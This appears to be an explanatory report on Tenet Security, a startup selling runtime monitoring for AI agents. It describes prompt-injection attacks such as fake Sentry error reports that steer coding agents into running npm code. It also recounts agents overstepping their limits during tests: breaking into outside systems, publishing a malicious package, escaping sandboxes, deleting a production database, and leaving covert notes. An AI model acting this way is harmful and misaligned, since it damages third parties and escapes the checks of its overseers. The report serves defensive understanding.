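# Tenet Security: a startup that tries to stop rogue AI agents before they act

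## What is Tenet Security, and what problem was it founded to solve?

Tenet Security is a cybersecurity startup that sells software for supervising AI agents. An AI agent is a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) connected to tools that let it run code or change a database as well as write text. Barak Sternberg and Nevo Poran, who had worked on AI security at the networking company Cisco, founded Tenet and launched it publicly on 17 June 2026. By then they had raised $6 million in seed funding, usually the first substantial money a startup takes from outside investors. They say their product predicts what an agent is about to do and blocks the action if it looks harmful.

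Tenet Security named two lead investors in its launch press release, The Westly Group and MizMaa Ventures. The Westly Group was an early investor in SentinelOne, a security company where Sternberg once worked. According to CTech's *Tenet raises $6 million in Seed funding*, Tomer Schwartz, founder of the security startup Dazz, and Lior Tal, former chief executive of the software company Coralogix, also invested. The press release lists both men as advisers but doesn't mention their investment, so at least two of Tenet's five named advisers have a financial stake in the company. The other three, David Schwed, Rick Scott and Israel Bryski, are former heads of security at the trading app Robinhood, the bank BNY and the investment firm MIO Partners, and heads of security are the people Tenet has to sell to.

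Tenet plans to spend the money on product development, its research group (Tenet Threat Labs), sales in North America, and support for more kinds of agent. According to the business database Startupim, the company was founded in May 2025 and had a staff of eight as of June 2026.

Tenet is probably a company with Israeli roots and an American headquarters, looking for most of its customers in North America. Kevin Townsend, in SecurityWeek's *Tenet Security Emerges From Stealth With $6 Million Seed Funding*, wrote that the company originated in Tel Aviv-Yafo and now has its headquarters in the US. In August his colleague Ionut Arghire, in SecurityWeek's *'Ghostjacking' Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, still called it an Israeli startup, and the contact number in a Tenet Security brochure has Israel's country code. Tenet issued the press release from Wilmington, Delaware, and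 placed its headquarters in "North America" without naming a city. Many American companies register in Delaware without working there, so the dateline is weak evidence of where Tenet operates.

### The founders and Cisco AI Defense

Both founders served in Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, which has produced many of the country's security entrepreneurs. Sternberg spent more than six years there, according to *Barak Sternberg*, a speaker profile from the security training organisation SANS. He has two degrees in mathematics and computer science from Tel Aviv University. He also worked as a senior researcher at SentinelOne and gave talks at the hacker conference DEF CON on breaking into smart devices and on malicious browser extensions. This is offensive security research, which means finding weaknesses in a system so that somebody can fix them.

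Sternberg and Poran then ran a security research company, Wild Pointer. According to Tenet, it had Fortune 500 customers and reached seven-figure annual revenue. They next went to Cisco to work on a product called AI Defense.

Cisco (2025) announced AI Defense in January 2025 as a product with two parts. The first is for companies that build AI applications. It finds the AI applications running in a company's cloud accounts, automatically tests their models for hundreds of possible safety and security faults, and screens them in use for attacks and leaks of sensitive data. The second is for companies whose employees use AI applications made by others. It shows the security team which applications people are using, blocks those the company has not approved, and tries to keep confidential data from leaving. The announcement does not mention agents.

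Sources describe Sternberg and Poran's role in AI Defense differently, though the descriptions are compatible. Tenet's press release says they "helped build" the product, while Townsend credits them with building its research team. Poran's speaker biography for AppSec Day Israel, a software security conference, says he was part of the product's founding team. Cisco also bought the AI security startup Robust Intelligence in October 2024, and it describes that company's work as "foundational" to AI Defense. It is safest to say that the two founders did early research for a product that many people built. The security trade calls such work red teaming. TechSpective's *Tenet Security Bets It Can Predict What Rogue AI Agents Will Do* gives the plainest description of the job, which was to break AI agents and then build defences against whatever had worked.

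If Startupim's founding date is right, the founders started Tenet about four months after Cisco announced AI Defense. They told CTech that their focus shifted as companies moved agents out of experiments and into everyday operations. Cisco, which they had left to work on this problem, noticed the same change. In February 2026, four months before Tenet's launch, Cisco (2026) announced an expansion of AI Defense that inspects agents' interactions in real time for signs that someone has manipulated the agents.

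### How an agent reads and acts

A language model alone takes in text and produces more text. To make an agent, developers wrap an ordinary program around the model and give the model a list of tools it can request. Suppose an employee asks the agent to find out why a web page keeps crashing. The model writes a request to open a file, and the surrounding program opens it and adds the contents to the model's input. The model then writes its next request, perhaps to run a test, and the loop continues until the model writes that the job is finished. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor work this way. They can read files, run commands on the developer's computer, query outside services and edit code.

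The outside services matter most for Tenet's argument. Many agents reach them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. The operator of a service, say one that collects error reports, provides an MCP server, a program that offers agents a set of actions such as "list the unresolved errors". Any agent that supports the standard can call those actions, and the answers are added as text to the rest of the model's input. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) criticizes coding agents for treating these answers as authoritative. The error service may be genuine, but the agent can't tell from that who wrote the text inside an error report.

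An agent also needs permission to act, and it usually uses somebody else's. A coding agent on a developer's laptop commonly runs with the developer's own privileges, so if she can read the company's private code, the agent can too. Other agents have their own credentials, such as a key to a database. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, a developer's editing software does not normally have standing permission to change a live database, and where it does, changes usually require a colleague's review or some other approval. That separation disappears when an agent is connected to both the database and the system that holds work requests, because the same program then reads the request and makes the change.

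These problems are worse because the model can't reliably distinguish instructions from the other text it reads. The developer's standing instructions, the employee's request and the contents of a retrieved document all reach it as one stretch of text, with no separate channel for commands. Labels can mark which part is which, but they are also text, and the model has only been trained to take them into account.

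Attackers exploit this with indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an agent will read so that the agent follows them. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gives the example of a job applicant who puts invisible text in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve it for interview. The model may well ignore such a line, but nothing in the way it receives text guarantees that it will.

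Older software has a similar weakness. In an SQL injection attack, somebody types a database command into a web form, and a badly written site passes it to the database, which runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending their own command and the form's contents separately, so that the database never treats the contents as a command. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns against expecting the same fix for language models. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* explains that developers can train a model to favour real instructions or mark the data for it, but the underlying technology "inherently does not distinguish between the two". The agency's researchers think prompt injection may never go away as completely as SQL injection can, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*. They prefer to think of the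 model as a "confusable deputy", a helper that an outsider can persuade to use its authority on the outsider's behalf.

This is the best-supported part of Tenet's case, because the NCSC has no product to sell. Tenet's researchers likewise write in their own post that the flaw lies in the models and that nobody can patch it as they would a wrong setting.

### What ordinary security tools check

Large companies already run several kinds of security software, and each asks a different question.

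- Endpoint monitoring watches the programs running on laptops and servers for behaviour typical of an attack.
- A firewall checks traffic passing between networks, or requests to a website, and blocks whatever breaks its rules.
- Access management checks who a user or program is, and whether that account may do what it is asking to do.

Suppose a customer service agent is allowed to read incoming emails and look up accounts. An email arrives with a hidden line telling the agent to copy the account list to an outside website. If the agent complies, the endpoint software records a familiar program doing roughly its usual work. The firewall handles one more encrypted connection from a program that makes hundreds, and the access system receives valid credentials for data the agent is allowed to open. Nobody has stolen a password or installed malware. Tenet calls this kind of takeover Agentjacking,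 which Infosecurity Magazine's *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* likens to indirect prompt injection.

Tenet overstates the gap in existing security tools when it claims in its brochure that endpoint tools track processes, access management tracks users, and neither shows what an agent actually does. A firewall that permits connections only to approved addresses would stop the upload in this example, whatever the agent's reasons for attempting it, and an account with access to one customer at a time would expose much less data. But these tools usually don't connect the action to the instruction behind it, so they have no record that the idea of copying the list came from a stranger's email and not from an employee.

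Tenet also argues that security teams do not know how many agents they have. Its press release says the true number is "as many as" five times what those teams realise, while its brochure drops "as many as" and says enterprises have five times more. Neither document explains how Tenet reached the figure, so it is better to treat it as a sales estimate, though employees plausibly do install agents without telling anyone.

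### The founders' thesis

From this, Sternberg and Poran concluded that the biggest security problem would be controlling what agents do once they have access to real systems, and that protecting the models themselves would matter less. Ynetnews' *AI security startup Tenet raises $6 million to protect enterprise AI agents* reports the same shift of focus. Their reasoning is roughly that nobody can make a model immune to planted instructions, and that a hijacked agent stays within its permissions, so tools that check permissions let it through. The defender therefore has to examine each action as the agent attempts it, which the industry calls runtime protection. Poran describes this as "the only place left to catch these threats". Tenet calls its version Agent-side Simulation and says it works out where an action leads before the action runs.

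The first step is sound and the second is often true, but the third does not quite follow. If a hijacked agent does damage within its permissions, a company can also give it fewer permissions or make it wait for a person's approval. Runtime protection appeals mainly to companies that want agents to keep broad access and work quickly, though many companies do. The larger startup Zenity makes the same case for securing agents rather than models, as *Zenity raises $125m to secure AI agents, not models* (Dina, 2026) reported.

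Computer systems have traditionally had three kinds of permission, which let a user or program read a file, write to it (change it) or execute it (run it as a program). TechSpective reports that the founders, Sternberg and Poran, want to add a fourth, "ingest", and that they think no current security software was built to watch for it.

When an ordinary program reads a log file, the contents do not normally decide what the program does next, unless it has a bug. When an agent reads the same file, a sentence in it can determine what the agent does next. Letting an agent read a file therefore gives anyone who can write to that file some influence over everything the agent can do. For an administrator, who can put text into a log is a more important question than whether the agent may see it. Anyone on the internet may be able to put text into a log of visits to a public website.

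It is less clear whether this calls for a new kind of permission. The claim that nothing watches for it is hard to reconcile with the founders' own history, since in January 2025 Cisco listed prompt injection among the threats AI Defense screened for. The claim holds up better for older firewalls and access systems. The danger seems to come from a combination of existing permissions. Tenet's researchers said nearly as much in August, according to SecurityWeek, when they traced their latest attacks to a single pattern, in which one agent both trusts text that outsiders can write and has the power to make changes.

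A company can break up that combination with its existing permission controls. In *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026), advisers to the security research firm IANS recommend that an agent that ingests logs and alerts be read-only, with its own identity and no more access than its task requires. These limits make the agent less useful. A coding agent that can read error reports but not change the code can only describe the fix, and someone else has to make it. The advisers also recommend that a person approve each infrastructure change with serious consequences.

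## In what ways do AI agents go rogue?

People call an agent "rogue" for at least four reasons. An outsider may have planted instructions in something the agent read. The agent may have made a destructive mistake with access it should never have had. It may have kept running, and costing its owner money, long after its work stopped being useful. Or it may have pursued its task recklessly, despite signs that it should stop. These causes overlap, but separating them is useful because a monitor that catches one can easily miss another.

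### Planted instructions

Most public examples of indirect prompt injection, including Tenet's, are demonstrations by security researchers. They are good evidence that the attack works, but not of how often criminals use it.

In 2025, researchers at the security company Tenable tested Gemini Cloud Assist, an AI assistant that helps Google's customers manage their cloud accounts. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini AI Hacks Involving Poisoned Logs, Search Results*, they found that an attacker could plant instructions for the assistant in logs. A customer who asked the assistant about those logs would unknowingly pass the instructions on. The attack could have helped someone steal data from the customer's cloud account, where the assistant worked. Google patched the flaw. SecurityWeek also reported that Google confirmed and mitigated a flaw that another firm, Noma, found in Gemini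 Enterprise.

This would be hard to detect from the assistant's actions alone, because reading logs and looking up cloud resources are its intended tasks. A monitor would also need the customer's request, the text the assistant read, and some record of who could have written that text.

In a related case, the hackers who stole from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 used the company's own AI tool against it. The operation began in June, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). The hackers got into two engineers' computers with a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement, then used a third engineer's computer to take $6.3 billion. The FBI blames North Korea. Binance says the attack also involved a tampered developer tool and an internal AI tool, according to Constantin's *Binance says a fake job interview led to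 its $6.3B hack* (2026).

The AI tool was involved in one of the many steps that led to the theft, so the theft is weak evidence about agents in particular. But it shows a limit of checking where instructions come from. Someone who controls an engineer's computer may not need to hide instructions in a document, because they can give them directly to any tool the engineer is signed in to. The request would then appear to come from a trusted employee, so the monitor would have to detect that she was behaving unusually, or that the action was too large for one person to approve.

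Binance detected the attack late on 29 October and tried to freeze withdrawals, but the hackers were still taking cryptocurrency nearly four hours after the first theft. Binance later rebuilt systems and revoked the affected engineers' credentials, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026).

### Destructive mistakes

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of a startup called PocketOS, the live database that its customers depended on. The agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus, was doing a routine task. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agent found an access key in the code it was scanning and used it to reach the database. It then deleted the database and the backups, and nothing stopped it. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026)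 reports that the agent apologised afterwards.

The startup's founder, Jer Crane, said three months of customer data was gone. He blamed Cursor and Claude, while many people online blamed him, according to *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026), an article on the French news site Numerama.

This is probably the easiest of the four causes to catch, because the harm is visible in the command. But the monitor has to check the command before it runs, since nobody can read an alert and respond in nine seconds. It also has to distinguish the live database from a test copy. Ideally it would detect that the key had not come with the task, though a rule against deleting production databases would work without that.

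Similar accidents have happened outside PocketOS. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes how an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season of television. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells software to prevent such damage, so its count is better treated as a sign that these accidents happen regularly than as a measure of how common they are.

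### Running on and wasting money

Tenet describes a runaway agent at one of its customers, but well-documented public cases of an agent simply wasting money are scarce, possibly because companies seldom have to disclose a large bill.

The nearest well-documented case involves an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In September 2026 Anthropic published an alignment assessment of four incidents from its cybersecurity tests, including this one from January. The model was supposed to break into a particular machine, but it accidentally made that machine unreachable by giving it a network address that clashed with another's. The model recognised that the exercise was now impossible and tried to quit, but the quit command didn't work because Anthropic had misconfigured the test software. It tried to quit seven more times.

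In between, it kept looking for another way to finish. It found a route to the internet that should not have been open, broke into an unrelated party's machine, and read one person's personal information. The run ended only when the model used up its token budget, which limits how much text it can read and write.

Every action in such a run may look fine on its own, so the monitor has to follow the whole run. Here it could have detected that the target was dead, that the agent had made no progress for a long time, and that the agent kept asking to stop. A spending limit has the great advantage of working without any understanding of the run. But it does not reliably limit harm, since this model had already broken into somebody's machine when it reached its limit.

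### Reckless pursuit of a task

In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Many of the tests were "capture the flag" challenges, in which the tester hides a piece of secret information on a machine and asks the model to break in and fetch it. The models were supposed to hack, but they hacked organisations that had no part in the tests.

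Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It found the Opus 4.6 case later. In all four, the model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, has a safeguard called "auto mode" that checks each proposed action before it runs. These test runs did not use it, but Anthropic later tested whether it would have stopped the three incidents disclosed first.

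| Model | What it did outside the exercise | What ended it | Share of actions auto mode would have blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package and entered a security firm's database | The session timed out | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded a real company's user records and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding | 55% |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated organisations' systems | It recognised a real company and stopped | 7% |
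| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outsider's machine and read personal information | It used up its token budget | Not tested |

Anthropic is most worried about Mythos 5. The model published its package on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. It needed an email account to register, and at one point it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that install new packages to test them. One firm's system leaked a credential, which the model used to get into that firm's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

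Throughout the run, the model mostly described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. Anthropic accepted this explanation in July but has since backed away from it. Its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, and the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly read the evidence that way in about 1% of cases. So the model could recognise signs that the systems were real, but it seems to have discounted them once it had a plan.

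Reminders helped only briefly. When the researchers replayed the run and inserted a message saying that only systems named in the task were in scope, the model stopped at once in 90% of replays. It stopped in 40% when they inserted the same message three steps earlier.

Opus 4.7 failed differently. It worked out that its target was a real company, but the company had almost the same name as the fictional one in the exercise, and the model assumed it had permission. It attacked the company's site in about 69% of unmodified replays, though in most of these it only read pages or data. A notice on the site that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23%, and an explicit note from the operator reduced it to zero. The internal research model did stop by itself, but this was partly luck, since it stopped in only 5.5% of replays from the same point.

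Anthropic was investigating its own products, and it has asked the research organisation METR for an independent investigation. Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to hack anything. That is reasonable, but the company's own tests give some cause for doubt. It built simulated software jobs that a model could not finish without probing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in about 60% of runs, while the newer Mythos 5.1 almost never did.

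The Google, Meta and Anthropic cases are not fully independent, because all three companies used the same outside testing firm, Irregular. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May. It guessed passwords at one company and used credentials it had found in a public repository at the other two. The fictional company in the exercise shared its name with a real one. Gemini stopped once it recognised that the companies were real. Irregular says it has since fixed the faults on its side.

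Meta's Muse Spark model exploited a vulnerability at another company after Irregular mistakenly left it with internet access, a Meta spokesperson told Gold in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Less is known about this case, but Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective after its investigation.

One firm's configuration mistakes therefore explain much, but not all, of the apparent pattern. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its own tests, and the model still took unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI's agents gained internet access on their own, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

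#### The intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit software flaws, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. The agents had no direct internet access, but they shared a service that supplied them with software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, they used this service to leave one another notes, then exploited a previously unknown flaw in it to get online. They reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to their exercises. Between 11 and 13 July, they used credentials left exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to break into its production systems and copy four private code repositories.

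Some of the exercises may have been impossible. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those made up 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed in their notes. OpenAI found that agents became more likely to join in as they used more tokens on a task, so a spending limit might have reduced the reckless behavior.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving notes and getting online. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to the test but advised that the test could continue. OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July, after it crashed, and restarted its cybersecurity tests two days later. Hugging Face found the intrusion through its own AI-assisted detection, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI did not connect its agents to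 the break-in until 20 July, a week after the break-in ended, and then shut the test down.

#### What a monitor would need

A monitor for recklessness needs a list of the systems that belong to the task. None of Anthropic's four prompts included one, which may be part of why auto mode would have blocked so little of what the internal research model did. The model's attack looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, and Anthropic had instructed auto mode to allow intended exercises.

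It is less clear whether the monitor should read the agent's reasoning. Anthropic ran a second monitor, which reviews records afterwards, on the same incidents. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it classified the activity as harmless based on the model's talk of a simulation. When the researchers hid the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. But the monitor needed the reasoning to catch the internal research model's incident, which it flagged only because the model eventually identified the harm in its reasoning. A careful company would probably judge each run both with and without the reasoning. Someone also has to be willing to stop the agent, as the June alert at OpenAI shows.

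### Do agents create new risks or inherit old ones?

Some security specialists see little new in these incidents. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar argues that the Hugging Face breach was mainly a failure of containment and that the basic security practices of the past three decades still determine the outcome. Much of the evidence supports him. PocketOS had left a powerful key in its code, Gemini guessed passwords, and Irregular left connections open.

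OpenAI accepts that basic security practices still apply, including least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access its task needs. But it argues that agents let an intruder work faster and more persistently. Agents share discoveries and combine weaknesses that look minor when a security team assesses them one by one. At Hugging Face, they went from running code in one place to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that they carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. The speed is real, but OpenAI also has a motive to stress how new this is, because novelty makes its missed warnings easier to excuse.

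McKerchar is probably right about what to fix first, since closing old access problems would have prevented most of these cases. But his view accounts less well for agents' ability to improvise. Cursor used a key it found in nearby code, which an ordinary program would not do. A review of permissions also would not have found the unknown flaw that let OpenAI's agents out. An agent's access includes whatever it can find and work out how to use, which may be far more than an administrator approved. Least privilege is still the right aim, but it is harder to achieve with agents because the company has to find every stray key before they do.

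## How did Tenet hijack AI agents, and what do its numbers mean?

Tenet's best-known attack, Agentjacking, used a key that websites publish on purpose. In June 2026, shortly before the company's public launch, its researchers showed that a stranger could use the key to send a fake error report to Sentry, a crash-reporting service, and that a coding agent reading the report later might run a program the stranger chose. In August they presented Ghostjacking, which applies the same idea to security logs and alerts.

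The attacks very likely work, since other researchers and at least one real attacker have made agents obey planted text in similar ways. The numbers are harder to interpret. Journalists have repeated that 2,388 organisations were exposed, that 100 targets ran Tenet's code (it is unclear what was counted), that the attacks succeed 85% or 90% of the time, and that half of the Fortune 500 is vulnerable. Most of these figures measure something narrower than they seem to.

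### How the fake error report works

When a web page crashes in a visitor's browser, code in the page sends a report to Sentry so that the site's developers can find the fault. The code needs a key to send the report, and any visitor can read the key because the code runs in their browser. Sentry documents this as safe. The key lets its holder submit reports but not read them or change any settings, so until recently the worst a stranger could do with it was send the developers junk reports.

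Sentry can't easily block these fake reports. *Emerging threats* (2026), by Serana Warren and Matej Bukovinski of Nutrient, explains why. They wrote it after Nutrient, a document software company, received fake reports of this kind. Any secret code for signing genuine reports would also have to be sent to the visitor's browser, where an attacker could copy it. Sentry could accept reports only from a customer's own web pages, but an attacker can submit a report without using a browser.

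Tenet's researchers wrote a fake report with a section headed "Resolution", laid out like the guidance that Sentry's MCP server gives to agents. It recommended a diagnostic program that the researchers had placed in npm, a public library of software packages. The attack took effect only when a developer asked her agent to look into unresolved errors, an ordinary request. The agent fetched the report through the MCP server, treated the recommendation as Sentry's, and downloaded and ran the program with the developer's privileges. According to Tenet, a malicious program run this way could collect the keys to a company's cloud accounts and the addresses of its private code.

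Tenet also tried telling the agents beforehand to treat anything from a tool as untrusted, but the agents still ran the program. Sternberg told TechSpective (2026) that when an agent finds what looks like a real problem, it reasons its way to the fix and treats the fix as the result of its own investigation, so it never applies the warning about outside data. That may be right, but a simpler interpretation fits the result equally well, which is that the model received both the warning and the planted advice as text and gave more weight to the advice.

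### What did Tenet count?

The clearest figure is 2,388, the number of organisations for which Tenet found a working public key. Only 71 of them, about 3%, are among the million most visited websites, according to Pinggy's *Agentjacking* (2026), a post by a company that sells networking tools. Most of the organisations are therefore probably small or little visited. The count also depends as much on the extent of Tenet's search as on how many organisations have published a key. Sentry's customers normally publish the key, and Sentry has millions of users, so a longer search would presumably find many more.

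The figure of "more than 100" is much less clear, because accounts disagree about what there were 100 of.

- In its own post, Tenet wrote that it saw more than 100 *agents* act on planted errors "in controlled testing".
- Infosecurity Magazine reported that the researchers confirmed the attack against more than 100 "real-world targets".
- In Hackread's *Agentjacking* (2026), the number refers to *organisations* whose AI assistants ran the test program.

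A hundred agents could belong to a hundred companies or to a handful. Many could also be sessions of the same product on the researchers' own machines, though not all, since Tenet's post claims confirmed runs at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers.

Reports differ on whether the largest company involved was hijacked or only exposed. Hackread describes a Fortune 100 technology company worth about $250 billion whose agents ran Tenet's code. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* includes a $250 billion company among the 2,388 that were only exposed. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* reports that one planted error took over all of the company's coding agents. Tenet's post does not claim this in its summary of the findings, and it would be surprising because each agent would have to read the error report and run the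 program separately.

Hackread reports that Tenet's testing ended on 17 June, but Tenet's post is dated 9 June and already includes the count of 2,388. Either the testing continued after Tenet published its totals, or one of the dates is wrong.

#### The 85% success rate

Tenet reported that the attack succeeded 85% of the time across Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, three of the most widely used coding agents. According to Hackread, the tests covered Windows, macOS and automated systems in the cloud. A single combined rate can hide large differences between the products. For example, if each product had a third of the runs, an 85% rate could mean that the attack succeeded every time against two of them and 55% of the time against the third.

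The 85% estimates how often an agent obeys a planted report once it has read it, not how likely an attack on a given company is to succeed. The Next Web describes the figure as a result of controlled tests, and it must come from runs that the researchers or a cooperating company could watch. If Tenet had planted reports at real companies and waited for its program to make contact from inside, it could have counted the agents that ran the program. It couldn't have calculated a success rate, because it would have heard nothing from agents that read the report and refused, or from companies where nobody asked an agent to look.

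Accounts differ on whether the agents behind the 85% figure had been warned. Pinggy says the figure comes from runs in which the agents had instructions to distrust tool output, while other coverage reports the rate and the failed warnings as separate findings. Pinggy also says that most of the other 15% stopped to ask the developer before running an unfamiliar program, which it calls a coincidence of how somebody had configured the agent. That seems too dismissive, because a setting that makes an agent ask first is a defence even if nobody chose it with this attack in mind.

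### Did the organisations agree to it?

Propelex (2026), another company's security blog, says the tests covered more than 100 "consenting organizations", as does Pinggy. Neither gives a basis for this claim. Tenet's phrase "controlled testing" could mean that the companies had agreed, or only that the program was harmless and the researchers could switch it off. According to Propelex, the program sent limited information back to Tenet in traffic labeled as responsible disclosure, which means reporting a flaw privately so that the owner can fix it.

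At least one company, Nutrient, unexpectedly received something very similar. On 3 June 2026, odd alerts began to appear in its error monitoring. They included a "Resolution" section that recommended a diagnostic program, and details written more for an AI agent than for a person. An engineer found nothing about the error online, so he asked his coding agent to look into it. The agent refused to run the program and warned him that its name imitated that of a genuine Sentry package.

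Nutrient's security team examined the program's code without running it. They found that it would send all of the computer's environment variables, settings that often include passwords and keys, to an outside server. It would also report which credential files were present and how large they were, but apparently not their contents. The program labelled its traffic with Tenet's name and the words "responsible disclosure". Nutrient treated the label as a fake meant to make theft look harmless, and reported the package to npm and Sentry as an attack.

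On 11 June, a public database of software vulnerabilities listed a nearly identical package as malicious, based on a finding by Amazon's security scanner. OSV's *MAL-2026-5563* (2026) records the same server and label, and describes the label as fake.

These packages may have been Tenet's own, though this is an inference. The label matches Propelex's description of the test, the fake advice matches Hackread's account of it, and 3 June is the day Tenet reported the problem to Sentry. Few outsiders would have known about the company or the method on that day, which was six days before the date on Tenet's post. However, Nutrient and the database both treat the author as an unknown attacker, and a criminal who had somehow learned of Tenet's work could have copied the label.

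If the packages were not Tenet's, criminals were already using the method before Tenet published it, and the threat is more urgent than a demonstration would suggest. If the packages were Tenet's, at least one company became part of the experiment without agreeing to it, and any developer who ran the program would have sent real passwords to a stranger's server.

Whether the companies consented to the test also affects how far the number 100 generalises. Companies that volunteer have probably already connected an agent to Sentry, or will do so for the test, so their results would be little evidence about other companies. If the companies didn't know about the test, the results would be much better evidence that the attack works in ordinary offices, but the lack of consent would also make the method harder to defend.

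Security researchers have argued about this before. In January 2025 it emerged that the security company Snyk had put packages aimed at Cursor users on npm, a public package registry. Gooding (2025), in *The Risks of Misguided Research in Supply Chain Security*, criticised Snyk for releasing them publicly, taking data and testing without authorisation. Gooding was writing for Socket, a competitor of Snyk, but the objection does not depend on who makes it, because a package on a public registry can reach people who never agreed to a test.

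Nutrient's experience also weakens Tenet's claim that the attack is invisible to every security control. A coding agent recognised it, Amazon's scanner flagged a close copy, and npm had already replaced another package from the same campaign with a harmless placeholder by the time Nutrient investigated. None of these was a firewall or a program monitoring the developer's computer, so the narrower claim that those tools miss the attack may well be true. A scanner's listing also doesn't protect a developer whose agent ran the program before it was listed.

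### Why exposure is not compromise

A published key means only that a stranger can put text into a company's error reports. For an attacker's program to run, somebody at the company must also have connected a coding agent to Sentry, a developer must ask the agent to look at the errors while the fake one is among them, and the agent must obey. A rough estimate multiplies these together:

organisations with a public key × share with a connected agent × share of those where a developer asks × share of those where the agent obeys

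Tenet's figures include the first number, 2,388, and arguably the last, 85%. Nobody has published the two in the middle, so the table uses invented values to show how much depends on those two numbers.

| Share with a connected agent (invented) | Share where a developer asks it to look (invented) | Organisations where the program would run |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | about 4 |
| 10% | 50% | about 101 |
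| 30% | 80% | about 487 |

The middle row is 2,388 × 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.85. Its result is close to Tenet's "more than 100" by coincidence, so the match isn't evidence for either number. The spread is more useful, because assumptions that all seem possible give answers more than a hundred times apart. The 85% matters far less than the share of companies with a connected agent. If the agents had obeyed half as often, each answer would fall by half, but that share could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

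The attack would still be harmful if it had few victims. Infosecurity Magazine notes that an attacker who has written one working report could send it to thousands of projects at once. Four victims would be enough if the other 2,384 attempts took almost no effort, particularly if one of the four was a large company. The calculation also leaves out the organisations whose keys Tenet did not find. But the figure of 2,388 exposed organisations does not mean that attackers could get into all of them. A head of security can answer the two missing questions for her own company in an afternoon by finding out whether any agent there reads Sentry and who uses that agent.

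### Sentry's reply and Tenet's answer

Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June. Sentry acknowledged it the same day but declined to fix it at the root, calling it "technically not defensible". According to Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, Sentry also said that the companies behind the models run their own software to screen for such attacks. Sentry introduced a filter, but it blocks only one piece of text from Tenet's demonstration, so an attacker could presumably get round it by changing the wording.

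According to Pinggy, Sentry says it cannot separate malicious reports from genuine ones because real error messages often contain bits of code and notes on how to fix the fault. This reasoning is convincing up to a point, since a filter strict enough to stop every planted command would also remove much of what developers want to read.

It is less convincing as a reason to do nothing more. Sentry receives the reports and also runs the MCP server that passes them to agents, and Tenet's fake report worked partly because it looked like that server's own guidance. Sentry could keep its guidance visibly separate from text written by strangers. Warren and Bukovinski at Nutrient argue for something like this. They want monitoring tools to show where each field came from and whether outsiders can write to it, and they want agents to preserve that information. This would not be a complete fix, since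 the model would read the labels as more text. But it would make the forgery harder, and a program outside the model could use the labels to decide which actions to allow.

Tenet accepts that Sentry can't solve the problem alone. Sternberg told TechSpective that Sentry can't see what happens in a customer's agent after the data leaves its servers, and that Anthropic knows too little about each customer's business to secure every conversation. He compares this to the early years of cloud computing, when the industry took a long time to agree which security jobs belonged to the cloud company and which to the customer. The Next Web reports that Tenet sees the agent's decision to act as the only remaining point at which to stop the attack.

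That answer leaves out the agent at Nutrient, which refused without Tenet's help. A company can also stop the attack earlier by disconnecting its agent from Sentry.

### Is Agentjacking a new class of attack?

Tenet introduced Agentjacking as "a new class of attack". Later in the same post, it correctly wrote that the innovation "is not a novel exploit" but how easily, and at what scale, someone can hijack agents.

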